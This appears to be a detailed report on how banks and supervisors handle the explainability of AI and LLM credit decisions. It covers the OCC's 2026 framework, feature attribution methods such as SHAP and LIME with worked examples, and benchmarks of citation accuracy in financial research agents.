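The OCC filled part of the gap on November 4, 2026, with a framework for its examiners, Bulletin 2026-54, titled *Super Intelligence* (2026). The title follows an executive order that adopted "super intelligence" as the term for what the law had called artificial intelligence, together with the technology's promise and potential. The framework covers uses such as credit decisions, payments and fraud detection, and is meant mainly for the generative and agentic systems that the April guidance leaves out.

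The OCC (2026) groups the framework's 16 components under six pillars. The last column below applies them to an invented case, an LLM that advises loan officers.

| Pillar | What examiners consider | Example for a lending model |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | What the system is permitted to do | It may recommend a refusal but may not send one |
| Risk | What follows if its output is unfit for purpose | Creditworthy applicants lose loans |
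| Control | What prevents unauthorised or unsafe actions | An officer reviews each recommendation |
| Oversight | Who monitors the system and answers for it | A named executive receives monthly error reports |
| Resilience | Whether the bank can contain and recover from a failure | Officers can assess loans if the provider's service goes down |
| Assurance | What evidence shows that the controls still work | Auditors rerun a sample of applications |

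Explainability comes up under the Risk pillar of the OCC's framework, but none of the 16 components is devoted to it. *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, lists explainability as one of several factors a bank could use to classify a system. Others include the consequences of a decision, whether the bank can reverse it and how independently the system acts. According to the compliance component, a system's complexity and opacity may make an outcome harder to explain, and using AI doesn't change a bank's legal obligations.

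The OCC judges a system's risk more by what it can do than by how sophisticated it is. In its example, a simple rules-based agent that can initiate transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps with internal drafts. On this view, an LLM that summarises the applicant's file needs less control than one that decides her case, even if the two are the same model. This seems sensible, although she could also be refused the loan if the officer reads only a summary that leaves out her long record of paying rent on time.

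The framework distinguishes a human "in the loop", who reviews and approves an output before the bank uses it, from a human "on the loop", who watches the system and can step in. Neither arrangement guarantees that the human understands the output.

The framework is optional for banks. It contains no enforceable standards, most of its suggestions describe what a bank "may" do, and the OCC doesn't expect banks to assess themselves against it. According to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026), the agency calls its approach technology-neutral and expects banks to act safely and lawfully whether their methods are traditional or new. It plans to revise the framework regularly. Morrison Foerster advise that the framework still gives banks insight into what examiners may look at, so many will probably prepare for that.

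### The dispute over borrowers

Better Markets, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, criticised the framework within three weeks. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026) reports the group's main complaint, that the OCC doesn't address the risk that AI will reject creditworthy people without a clear reason. Evan LeFlore, who runs the group's AI programme, asked how a bank that can't explain a refusal can call its processes credible. His colleague Phillip Basil said the framework omits the principle that boards and senior managers are ultimately responsible for a bank's risks, and is inconsistent about whether AI is a separate risk category.

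The first complaint is slightly overstated, because the compliance component does mention that outcomes may be hard to explain. But Better Markets is right that the framework sets no expectation for what a bank should do about it. Basil's point about boards is similar. Under the framework, a board "may" assign responsibility for AI, which is much weaker than making the board responsible. His charge of inconsistency also has some basis. The OCC tells examiners not to treat AI as a separate risk category and says banks need not define a separate appetite for AI risk (how much of it they will accept), yet one component suggests that the board may establish one.

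The framework lets OCC examiners ask about a bank's reasons for refusing credit, but gives them no standard for judging the reply. The OCC could answer that Regulation B already requires those reasons to be accurate, so examiners don't need a second rule for AI. That is a fair answer about the law, but it is weaker as an answer about supervision because applicants can't test the lender's model. The duty therefore depends heavily on someone else checking whether the reasons are true, and examiners are in the best position to do it.

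A week earlier, according to NJTODAY.NEWS, Better Markets argued in a broader report that lenders should have to guarantee an explanation to anyone who gets an unfavourable credit decision involving AI, and that independent auditors should check the models. The audits would probably change more than the guarantee, since refused applicants can already obtain the principal reasons. In August, Better Markets (2026) had told Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee that AI was a matter of who benefits, who pays and who is accountable for automated financial decisions.

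The Federal Reserve's leaders also differ in emphasis. Governor Michael Barr gave the November warning about rent and employment records that PYMNTS reported. Detecting such a proxy takes a global explanation, because a single letter that gives "length of employment" as a reason looks harmless. Only a comparison of many applicants would show that the model uses employment gaps in a way that mostly penalises, say, mothers. Barr's speech on November 16, *Some potential financial stability implications of artificial intelligence* (2026), was the fourth he had devoted entirely to AI in a year.

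*Fed's Bowman* (Campbell, 2026) reported in July that Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, thought banks should decide their own best uses for emerging technologies. She has also asked whether existing guidance on AI is "fit for the future", according to Goodwin.

FinRegLab's factsheet *Framework for Managing Machine Learning Models* (2026), published shortly before the April guidance, found that uncertainty about what regulators expect had already affected banks' adoption of machine learning for underwriting, especially at small and medium-sized banks. Fewer official expectations don't necessarily lead to more AI in lending, because a small bank that can't tell what would satisfy an examiner may keep its scorecard.

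### Why the usual rules strain

The fullest analysis of this problem from the supervisors' side is a September 2025 paper by Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, published by the Financial Stability Institute, the part of the Bank for International Settlements that works with financial supervisors. They reviewed model risk guidelines from Canada, Japan, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom and the United States. Both American documents they reviewed have since been withdrawn.

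Most of the guidelines don't mention explainability, but their requirements depend on it. Directors must understand a model well enough to challenge it. Developers must document its theory, logic and limits, and independent validators must judge whether its design is sound. A validator can ask why a scorecard deducts 35 points for late payments and check the answer against past borrowers, but an LLM has no such point values to ask about.

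Pérez-Cruz and colleagues point out a difficulty with how the guidelines treat risk. Banks must rate the risk of their models and apply the requirements more intensively to the riskier ones. An opaque model in an important role will get a high rating, partly because it is opaque, so the rules require the most explanation for the models that are hardest to explain. This could equally be a sign that the rules are working, since they may be intended to make it hard to use a poorly understood model for an important purpose.

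Other difficulties are more specific to LLMs:

- **Suppliers.** Few financial firms can afford to build an LLM, and a supplier may refuse to reveal how its model works or what data it learned from.
- **Changes.** Some guidelines require a set procedure when a model changes, but it isn't clear what counts as a change if a model updates automatically as new data arrive.
- **Correct answers.** A bank can check a default prediction against what the borrower later did. For some newer uses of generative AI, such as drafting a report, there may be no ready answer to test against.
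- **Audience.** Most guidelines don't distinguish between the explanations that directors, customers and supervisors need.

The paper is sceptical about the available ways of explaining LLMs. One way is to trace the model's internal steps. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic did this for Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of its smaller models, using "attribution graphs", which partly reconstruct the steps between a prompt and the response. Another way is to read the reasoning that the model writes out, but the paper warns that this may resemble a person's reasoning without reflecting how the model reached its conclusion. The paper also lists weaknesses in tools that estimate each input's influence, including inaccuracy and instability, and suggests that banks may need several methods at once.

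Supervisors expect the problem to last, because firms may never learn how the underlying models were trained. Not knowing this is somewhat different from being unable to explain an output. A bank could know every document in the training data and still not know why the model refused a particular applicant. It could also find out by experiment that her short credit history was decisive without knowing anything about the training data.

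### How other supervisors approach it

The authorities the paper covers agree on the general aim, but they differ in how they treat a model the firm doesn't fully understand. The table gives their positions as of September 2025.

| Place | Source | Position |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Prudential Regulation Authority, 2023 principles | Poor explainability counts towards a model's complexity; users must understand its merits and limits |
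| Canada | Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions, 2023 draft | Validators should ensure that the relevant people can understand the model |
| Singapore | Monetary Authority of Singapore, fairness principles and 2024 review | Customers should be able to query, appeal and seek review of AI-driven decisions; established methods for explaining generative AI are lacking |
| Switzerland | FINMA, 2024 guidance | Closer scrutiny where a firm must justify decisions to clients, investors or others |
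| Japan | Financial Services Agency, 2021 principles | Firms may have to validate a supplier's model on the best information available |
| United Arab Emirates | Central bank, 2022 standards | A supplier's model that the firm doesn't fully understand is not fit for purpose |

Read literally, the Emirati standard in the table would rule out practically every commercial LLM, since no bank fully understands one. The Japanese approach would let a bank proceed with what the supplier discloses and what the bank can learn by testing. This is more workable, but how well a bank can validate a model then depends on how much the supplier discloses. In a 2024 British survey, half of the firms said they only partly understood the AI they used, because it came from third parties.

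The approach of FINMA, the Swiss supervisor, is closest to an applicant's interests. Where firms had to justify decisions to outsiders, FINMA examined what drove the system's results and how the system behaved under different conditions. A bank can test how an LLM behaves under different conditions without access to its internals.

For insurers, the International Association of Insurance Supervisors published more specific advice in July 2025. Its paper suggests that supervisors should require meaningful explanations when a system materially affects consumers or an insurer's solvency. An insurer could use only simple models, or use complex ones only to challenge and refine traditional calculations. It could also use complex models only with explanation tools, and choose a simpler model if the risks are high or the tools are too limited. If it can't make a model as explainable as it wants,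 it should consider other protections, such as human oversight. An insurer could therefore follow the paper either by avoiding opaque models or by using them with safeguards.

### Accepting less explanation for better performance

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues propose that supervisors openly accept a trade-off. They argue that a complex model may predict losses better than a simple one, and that forbidding it would then make the bank worse at managing its risks. A rule requiring results to be intuitive can have this effect. The paper cites Dutch regulators, who observed that AI sometimes produces estimates of credit exposure that look wrong to an expert but prove more accurate than those of traditional models.

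As a first step, a supervisor could make developers justify choosing a complex model over a simpler one, by showing how much better it performs in a variety of scenarios. The bolder step is a waiver. A bank could use a model that falls short of the explainability standard if its performance is "unambiguously and significantly better" and the shortfall is limited. In return, the bank would accept safeguards such as:

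- frequent tests of whether the model gives stable, repeatable results, some of them by outsiders
- continuous monitoring of its outputs
- stronger controls on data and more human oversight
- automatic "circuit breakers" that stop the model in extreme conditions
- readiness to withdraw the model quickly once a flaw appears, if its use could seriously harm the bank or its customers

The paper separately considers models that calculate a bank's required capital, the owners' money that absorbs losses before depositors are at risk. Some banks are allowed to use their own models for this, so a model that underestimates risk lets a bank hold too little capital. The paper suggests limiting complex AI models to certain kinds of exposure, or setting a stricter output floor for them, which caps how far a model can reduce the requirement.

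A hypothetical bank has risk-weighted assets (the value of its loans adjusted for their riskiness) of €1 billion under a standard formula. At a minimum ratio of 8%, it would need €80 million of capital. Its own AI model estimates lower risk and puts risk-weighted assets at €600 million, which would cut the requirement to €48 million without a floor. But under Basel III, the international standard, the fully phased-in floor is 72.5% of the standard figure, so the bank must count €725 million and hold €58 million. If supervisors set a floor of 85% for opaque models, it would have to hold €68 million.

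The floor is attractive because it works even if nobody understands the model. However badly the model underestimates risk, the bank's capital can't fall below a known level. The bank still gets some benefit from a good model, since €68 million is less than €80 million.

The case for a waiver depends on the complex model being better than an interpretable one. The paper cites a 2023 report by the Canadian supervisor and the Global Risk Institute, which found that complex models don't necessarily predict more accurately. A strict reading of "unambiguously and significantly better" would therefore rule out many complex models.

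The proposal also protects the bank more than the applicants it rejects. An output floor limits the damage if the bank makes too many bad loans, but it doesn't help someone wrongly refused a good one. Stability tests have a similar gap, because the LLM that rejected the applicant for her short credit history but cited her debt and late payments might do the same on every run and pass. A waiver from a supervisor also wouldn't release an American lender from its duty to give her the true reasons.

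The paper notes that supervisors tend to set higher standards of explainability for decisions that a firm must justify to customers, and it argues that any waiver should take into account how risky the use is. It concludes that a lack of explainability may confine LLMs to low-risk activities. By that reasoning, a bank would find it much easier to get a waiver for a model that sorts internal documents than for one that refuses loans.

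## Can outsiders work out which inputs mattered?

A bank that can't look inside a model can still change an application, submit it again and compare the results. LIME and SHAP, the two best-known tools for explaining an opaque model's decisions, run this experiment systematically. *Trade-offs in Financial AI* (2026) describes SHAP as widely adopted in credit risk, and LIME as a quick but possibly unstable method for prototypes.

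Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin published LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) in 2016. LIME generates many altered copies of the application, such as one with debt payments at 44% of income and one with three late payments, and records the model's output for each. It then fits a simple linear formula to the results, giving the copies closest to the original the most weight. The formula might show that, near this applicant's figures, each extra percentage point of debt payments adds 1.5 points to the probability of refusal. But the formula only approximates the model, so a lender also needs to know how accurate it is around that applicant, as *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) points out.

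### Dividing up a refusal

Suppose an LLM gives the applicant a 0.80 probability of refusal and the reference applicant 0.20. (This is a different model from the one that refused her over her short credit history.) The lender wants to divide the 0.60 difference among her three features. It submits eight applications, one for each possible combination of her figures and the reference applicant's.

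| Figures taken from the applicant | Probability of refusal |
|---|---|
| None | 0.20 |
| Debt payments | 0.40 |
| Late payments | 0.35 |
| Credit history | 0.25 |
| Debt payments and late payments | 0.70 |
| Debt payments and credit history | 0.45 |
| Late payments and credit history | 0.40 |
| All three | 0.80 |

The simplest approach is to start from the reference applicant and swap in one of her figures at a time. The probability rises by 0.20 for debt, 0.15 for late payments and 0.05 for history. These add up to 0.40, which leaves a third of the difference unexplained. The lender could instead start from her application and swap in one reference figure at a time. The probability then falls by 0.40, 0.35 and 0.10, which add up to 0.85, more than the whole difference. Both approaches fail because debt and late payments reinforce each other. Together they add 0.50, but separately they add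 0.20 and 0.15.

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley solved a general version of this problem in 1953, for players who earn a payoff together and have to divide it. The players join one at a time, and each gets credit for how much the payoff changes when they join. A player's Shapley value is their average credit over every possible order. Here the players are the model's features, and three features can join in six orders.

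| Order of joining | Debt payments | Late payments | Credit history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debt, late payments, history | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Debt, history, late payments | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| Late payments, debt, history | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Late payments, history, debt | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| History, debt, late payments | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| History, late payments, debt | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
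| Average (Shapley value) | 0.292 | 0.242 | 0.067 |

In the third row, late payments raise the probability from 0.20 to 0.35, debt raises it to 0.70, and the short history raises it to 0.80. Before rounding, the averages sum to 0.60.

For a feature i among n features, the general formula is:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

S is a set of features that doesn't include i, |S| is the number of features in it, and the sum runs over all such sets. v(S) is the model's output when the features in S have the applicant's values and the others have reference values. The first bracket is the fraction of orders in which exactly the features in S join before i. For debt, the sum is ⅓ × 0.20 + ⅙ × 0.35 + ⅙ × 0.20 + ⅓ × 0.40, which is again 0.292.

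The main argument for this formula is a uniqueness proof, which Chen and Guo (2026), in *Shapley in Context*, restate. Only Shapley's method has all four of these properties:

- The values sum to the whole difference.
- Two features with the same effect in every combination get the same value.
- A feature that never has any effect gets zero.
- If a lender adds two models' outputs together, each feature's value for the total is the sum of its values for the two models.

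SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, estimates Shapley values for machine learning models. According to *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026), it became the de facto standard for explaining single outputs, partly because a fast version exists for models built from decision trees. That version doesn't work on LLMs. Researchers also use SHAP to judge the reasons that models give in words.

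The choice of reference applicant affects the result. If the reference applicant also spent 46% of income on debt, the starting probability would be 0.40. Late payments would then get 0.325, history 0.075 and debt nothing, although neither the model nor the application has changed. Debt would get nothing because it would no longer distinguish her from the reference, even though it would still count against her. Regulation B gives lenders a similar choice of comparison group for a scorecard. A lender can also average over a sample of past applicants instead of using one reference person. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (Pratama and Tseng, 2026) used a sample of 200 to study a credit model.

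### What it means to remove a fact from a prompt

In a prompt, a feature is a stretch of text, so the lender has to decide what the text should look like without it. Chaudhary, Agarwal and Alladi (2026) warn in *TabSHAP* that deleting single tokens can corrupt the application, for example by turning "Age: 50" into "Age: 0", so that the model responds to a nonsensical value. Their method removes the whole field, including its label. Chen and Guo instead substitute a reference value, as in the table of refusal probabilities.

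Removing an input and substituting another value measure different things. An application that doesn't mention credit history isn't the same as one with a ten-year history, and a model might treat the gap as neutral or as a warning sign. Substitution always produces a complete application, but the lender has to choose the substitute.

Chaudhary and colleagues tested their method on an LLM with eight billion weights, which they had trained further to predict people's incomes and diagnose heart disease. When they removed fields in order of estimated importance, the LLM's confidence in its original answer fell faster than when they removed fields at random or in the order that SHAP gave for a decision-tree model. This is good evidence that the ranking reflects how the LLM behaves, although the test removes fields in the same way as the method does.

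TabSHAP is less suited to writing a refusal letter, because it measures how much each feature changes the model's answer but not in which direction. A long credit history that helped an applicant could rank as high as a debt that hurt her. A lender that copied the top four features into an adverse action notice might list one of her strengths as a reason for refusing her.

Wording can also affect the result. Chaudhary and colleagues had to combine the probabilities of different spellings of an answer, such as "Yes" and "yes", because relying on one spelling made the attributions unstable. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) examined the effect of grouping age into bands. The more the grouping changed a model's output, the more SHAP's value for age tended to change, with correlations of 0.42 to 0.76. For LIME, the correlation was only about 0.10. An attribution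 for "debt payments: 46% of income" may therefore not hold for "she spends nearly half her income on debt", and the lender would have to repeat the analysis to find out.

### Random answers and millions of combinations

*llmSHAP* (Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik, 2025) shows that the randomness in an LLM's answers breaks the rule that the values sum to the total. The calculation uses most combinations more than once, and the terms no longer cancel if the model answers differently each time. Storing the first answer for each combination and reusing it restores the rule but makes the model look more consistent than it is. A lender could instead average many answers per combination. If its supplier returns only text, the lender might submit the application for each combination 100 times and count the refusals. Three features give eight combinations, so this would take 800 calls.

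The number of combinations doubles with every added feature. Three features need 8 evaluations, but twenty need 1,048,576, which would take about 12 days per applicant at one second each. If every token counts as a feature, a 200-token application has about 1.6 × 10⁶⁰ combinations. Naudot and colleagues add that each evaluation takes more computation with reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering.

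The usual approach is to test only a sample of the combinations. KernelSHAP, one of the SHAP methods, does this and estimates the values by regression. *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* (2026) explains that it concentrates on very small and very large sets of features, where the effect of a single feature is easiest to see. Chaudhary and colleagues used at most 800 combinations per case, about 5% of the 16,384 possible with the 14 features in their income data. Sampling error is unlikely to reverse the order of debt (0.292) and history (0.067), but with too few samples it could easily reverse the order of debt and late payments.

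### Facts that overlap

Many features of a borrower carry nearly the same information. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that no ranking of such features can reflect the model, stay the same after retraining and put every feature in order all at once. If salary and bonus predict default equally well, one training run may produce a model that relies on salary, and the next a model that relies on bonus. A ranking that reflects each model has to change between them unless it reports salary and bonus as tied.

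To see how this could affect refusal letters, researchers simulated 10,000 loan applications with five correlated kinds of income, and trained 25 decision-tree models that differed only in their random starting points. Of 6,602 refused applicants, 43.2% got a different top reason depending on the model. Real loans from Lending Club showed no such instability. Some of their features were correlated too, but one was always clearly more important than the other. So a lender can only tell whether it has this problem by testing its own data.

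Caraker and colleagues propose averaging the SHAP values of at least 25 models and reporting ties where the order is uncertain. This made the top reason in the simulation completely stable. But a refused applicant is entitled to the reasons of the model that refused her, and an average over 25 models could misstate them unless the lender also averages the decisions. Likewise, a reason that changes after retraining isn't necessarily false, since a different input may really matter most in the new model. The method is also impractical for a bank that rents an LLM, because the bank can't have the supplier train 25 copies.

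Pratama and Tseng's model hardly seemed to use an applicant's record of past default, which ranked sixteenth of 17 features. But it relied heavily on the loan's grade, which they say already reflects the borrower's credit record. A letter based on these attributions would cite the grade and leave out the default, so the applicant wouldn't learn what had lowered her grade.

### When the tools disagree

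For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and financial firms. Twenty-two almost always used several explanation methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen them disagree. One data scientist had seen a bankruptcy count towards a loan denial in one explanation and against it in another.

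Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods on four datasets. The methods disagreed more about German loan applicants, with 20 features each, than about criminal defendants, with seven. They disagreed most about the words in news articles, where most pairs of methods gave the same rank to fewer than a tenth of the top words. The researchers also showed practitioners conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, the practitioners used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or didn't know what to do.

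More recent comparisons of SHAP and LIME on credit data have similar results. In *Feature Importance Depends on Properties of the Data* (2025), the two methods shared six of their top ten features on German loan data. Pratama and Tseng found that the two methods shared eight of their top ten features but only one of their top three. LIME's most important feature, owning a home, ranked eleventh in SHAP. Some of this gap may come from the samples, since the researchers ran SHAP on 100 applicants and LIME on 50. The order of the features matters because a refusal letter rarely lists more than four reasons.

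Pratama and Tseng appear to have used the same 32,581 loans that Caraker and colleagues call Lending Club. Retraining on that dataset didn't reorder any pair of correlated inputs, so an attribution can be stable under one method and still conflict with another method's.

The tools disagree partly because they measure different things. LIME estimates how the output responds to changes near the applicant's figures, while SHAP divides the whole difference between her output and a reference output among the inputs. Suppose the probability of refusal rises steeply until debt payments reach 40% of income and then levels off. If LIME mostly used copies close to 46%, it would find that debt hardly matters, whereas SHAP could still rank debt as the largest factor, and both would be correct. For an American refusal letter, SHAP's comparison seems more suitable, since both of Regulation B's accepted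 methods also compare the applicant with other people.

### What an attribution can't predict

A Shapley value of 0.292 for debt does not show that paying off some debt would help the applicant, because it is calculated from a table of refusal probabilities in which debt payments are either 46% or 25% of income. Two models could have the same probabilities in all eight rows, and therefore the same 0.292 for debt, even if cutting her debt payments to 43% would raise the probability of refusal in one model and lower it in the other.

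Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove a general version of this in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. Their theorem covers SHAP and similar methods, applied to models about as flexible as ordinary neural networks. For any attribution, there are models that share it but behave in opposite ways near the applicant's figures. Someone who sees only the attribution has no guarantee of doing better than random guessing at which kind of model produced it. A positive value doesn't show that raising a feature would raise the output, and a zero doesn't show that the model ignores it.

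The theorem concerns the worst case, and real models might be easier to interpret. So the researchers trained neural networks on standard datasets and tested whether SHAP could predict if raising a feature's value would raise the output. SHAP's predictions were close to random guessing. LIME and other methods that use only inputs near the case in question could do better on simple tables of data, but not on images.

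The theorem doesn't make 0.292 wrong as a share of the difference between two applicants, so a lender can still use it that way to explain a past refusal, as long as it doesn't present the number as a forecast. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend testing the effect of a particular change by making that change to the input and querying the model directly. Finding the smallest change that would flip a decision requires a separate search. All of this assumes an honest lender, since whoever controls a model can manipulate its attributions.

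### Can these methods meet financial requirements?

In *Position*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), Guo, Wu and Yiu argue that outsiders can't work out which inputs mattered. The paper covers six regulatory frameworks, from the EU, the US, the UK, Singapore, Hong Kong and the Bank for International Settlements. They argue that exact SHAP values are infeasible to compute for tokens, that LIME's rankings vary between runs on the same input, and that the reasons models write out are unfaithful. They call the status quo "regulatory compliance theater" and want either fundamental advances in understanding LLMs or limits on LLM use that match what current methods can explain.

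The argument about computation is correct, but it doesn't prove much. A refusal letter mentions debt payments, not the token "46", so a lender can attribute the decision to whole fields. The letter also needs only the principal reasons, for which an estimate may be good enough. Exact values would still be impractical to compute for the 21 features in AlMarri and colleagues' loan prompts, which have 2,097,152 combinations. The lender would have to sample combinations and then show that sampling error doesn't change the reasons it gives.

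The evidence on LIME is mixed. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* found that its results for the same case varied 2.5 to 4.6 times as much as SHAP's, but *Feature Importance Depends on Properties of the Data* rated LIME the most stable of six methods on German loan data. A lender can also reduce this random variation by generating more altered copies of the case. Even if LIME were too unstable to use, that wouldn't rule out SHAP.

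The frameworks also differ in whether they bind lenders. The Bank for International Settlements doesn't make rules for lenders, and much American supervisory guidance on AI is optional. The position paper's claim is more convincing for binding duties such as ECOA's accuracy requirement. For those duties, disagreement between methods is probably a bigger problem than the amount of computation they need, because when SHAP and LIME give different principal reasons, a faster computer won't show which is correct.

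Chen and Guo conclude nearly the opposite, that Shapley values with a chosen reference are reliable for language models on financial text. They prove that the values meet certain expectations. For example, if a word raises the output in every context, its value can't be negative. They also work through examples with FinBERT, a small language model that scores how positive a financial text is from −1 to 1. A sentence about a company reporting "strong earnings" scored 0.94, and "strong" got 0.95 of the difference from a neutral sentence. When they replaced "strong" with "stable", the score fell only to 0.87, but the adjective's value dropped to 0.57 and the value of "earnings" rose from 0.05 to 0.34. They explain that "stable" is vague without "earnings", so the two words share the credit.

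In another of their examples, a different model read a description of the Voleon Group, a hedge fund, and gave it a 64% probability of belonging to the technology sector and only 14% for finance. The Shapley values traced this to the phrase "artificial intelligence and machine learning", which added 0.50 to the technology score, while the phrases about investment and trading had little effect. Because the method exposed a mistake in the model here, the example suggests that it does more than produce plausible explanations that agree with financial intuition.

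Still, these examples don't refute Guo and colleagues. They mostly involve two or three phrases that the researchers picked from a short sentence, and models much smaller than the LLMs a bank might rent. A loan application has more facts, many of which overlap, and nobody knows in advance which ones the model relied on. The guarantees also hold only if a word pushes the model's output in the same direction in every context. A lender can check this for three features by looking at eight rows, but can't check it this way for twenty features.

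Lenders cannot yet rely on looking inside the model to work out which inputs mattered. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) rates methods that trace an LLM's internal workings as immature and "not yet a compliance instrument".

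## What does source attribution show?

With source attribution, a sentence in an LLM's credit memo such as "debt payments are 46% of income" would come with links to the applicant's payslip and loan statements, so a loan officer could check it. The figures in the memo may be wrong, because the model misread a payslip or wrote down something that isn't in the file. Feature attribution, by contrast, takes the figures in an application as given and estimates how much each one mattered.

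### How an answer gets its citations

Most systems that cite sources use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software finds relevant passages and gives them to the model along with the question. Suppose the applicant's file contains payslips, bank statements, a credit report and the lender's credit policy.

1. Software extracts the text and splits it into short passages.
2. It builds an index so that it can search the passages quickly.
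3. When the officer asks about her debts, it ranks the passages by relevance and picks the best few.
4. The model reads those passages and writes an answer.
5. The model adds citations as it writes, or a separate step looks for a supporting passage for each finished sentence.

The model may receive only a small part of the file. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, split their documents into passages of about 100 tokens and gave the model only the five that best matched the words of each question. If the search misses the page that lists a third loan, the memo will probably omit that loan, and no citation will show that it is missing.

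The timing of citations seems to matter less. *FinLFQA* (2025), which tested eight LLMs on long answers to financial questions, found that citing sources while writing worked about as well as adding citations afterwards.

Anthropic's *Citations* describes a commercial version of source attribution that splits the customer's documents into sentences and has the model cite them by position. Software then retrieves the quoted text and its location, so the quotation comes from the document rather than the model's memory. The service can't cite a scanned PDF that has no extractable text, which is a problem for a lender whose applicants submit photographs of their payslips. It also doesn't guarantee a citation for every value a bank asks it to extract, and Anthropic tells customers to check for missing ones. *FinRAGBench-V* (2025) adapts a method that cites a position on the page image instead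 of a sentence, which could help with scans and charts.

Retrieval greatly improves citations. *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (2026) tested LLMs that sort anti-money-laundering alerts and cite evidence for their reasons. Without retrieval, the model scored 0.62 for citation validity and 0.54 for whether the evidence supported its reasons. Retrieval raised these scores to 0.96 and 0.83. A fuller system, which also rejected invalid citations automatically, reached 0.98 and 0.88.

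### What the products show their users

Financial research products now present citations as a main feature. AlphaSense's *Get answers and insights using natural language with Generative Search* describes a research service that shows users the plan the system followed and a summary with inline citations. Clicking a citation opens the source with the relevant passage highlighted, and users can highlight any sentence of the answer to have it verified. AlphaSense also advises users, in *Review source documents, find relevant passages, and take action on insights*, to read the text around a passage to verify its meaning.

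Credit memo tools also cite their sources. S&P Global's *A Bank Uses AI Backed by Trusted Data* (2026) describes Credit Memo Builder, which drafts memos with inline citations and shows a "confidence ratio" for the quality of the information. It also displays the AI's "chain of thought", though a model's written reasons may not be faithful. Banks can upload their own documents, but the case study describes source tracing only for S&P Global's data. Moody's says in *Automated credit memo* that its tool cites all the sources the AI used. According to The TRADE's *Bloomberg embeds agentic AI into the Terminal*, Bloomberg offers "transparent source attribution" in ASKB, an assistant that draws on filings, news and research.

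These are the makers' own descriptions, and neither AlphaSense's guide nor S&P Global's case study gives an error rate for its citations.

### Precision and recall

Researchers usually score citations with two measures. Citation precision is the share of citations that support their claim. Citation recall is the share of claims that have full support from their citations. An invented credit memo makes ten claims and carries ten citations:

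| Type of claim | Claims | Citations | Citations that support their claim | Claims fully supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One good citation | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Two good citations, both needed | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| One citation that doesn't support the claim | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| No citation | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 10 | 10 | 7 | 6 |

Precision is 7 out of 10, or 70%, and recall is 6 out of 10, or 60%.

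The claim about the applicant's debt needs two citations. The 46% figure doesn't appear in either document. Her payslip shows an income of $3,000 a month, her loan statements show payments of $1,380, and 1,380 ÷ 3,000 = 0.46. An officer who opens both documents still has to do the division, so *FinLFQA* also scores whether an answer gives its calculation steps and the financial knowledge it relies on.

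A model can improve one measure without improving the other. If it dropped the three bad citations from this memo, precision would rise to 100% while recall stayed at 60%. An officer who checked every citation would find them all correct, although four of the ten claims had no support. Neither measure penalises the memo for leaving out a loan.

### Three questions about a citation

The officer may want to know three different things about a citation, and each takes more work to check than the one before.

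| Question | How to check | Who can check |
|---|---|---|
| Does the passage exist? | Search the document for the quoted words | Anyone, or a simple program |
| Does it support the claim? | Compare the claim with the passage, including its dates and units | A careful reader or, less reliably, another model |
| Did the model rely on it? | Remove the passage and run the model again | Someone with access to the model |

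Leading models usually cite working links to relevant pages, but those pages often don't support the claims. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 LLMs that searched the web and wrote cited reports on 130 research questions. For the 11 closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of the links worked, and at least 80% of the cited pages were on the right topic. But the cited page supported the facts in the claim only 39% to 77% of the time, depending on the model.

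The PricewaterhouseCoopers researchers also varied how many tool calls, such as web searches, two of the models could make. With at most two calls, the cited pages supported about 80% of the facts for both models. With up to 150, support fell to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 17% for GPT-5.4, although the links still worked and stayed on topic. Trusting the longer investigation more, as an analyst might well do, would have been a mistake in this experiment.

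The scores may be somewhat harsh because the software applied a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, including any it was not meant to cover. Other tests have produced quite different numbers. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites one benchmark on which citation accuracy ranged from 78% to 94%, and another on which the best system scored 65% for citation quality. A bank can't learn much from a vendor's claim of, say, 90% accuracy without knowing the task and the grading rules.

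### Tests on financial reports

*Deep FinResearch Bench* (Haque, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2026), a study by JPMorganChase researchers, tested citations in equity reports, a kind of document that banks produce. Four commercial research agents wrote the reports in the style of a professional firm. An LLM extracted about 20 to 27 claims per report, and another compared each claim with the page it cited.

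| Agent | All claims supported | Claims about numbers | Descriptive claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 86.0% | 84.9% | 89.4% |
| Perplexity | 75.6% | 73.7% | 88.7% |
| Gemini | 69.6% | 68.8% | 75.4% |
| Grok | 53.2% | 50.2% | 61.9% |

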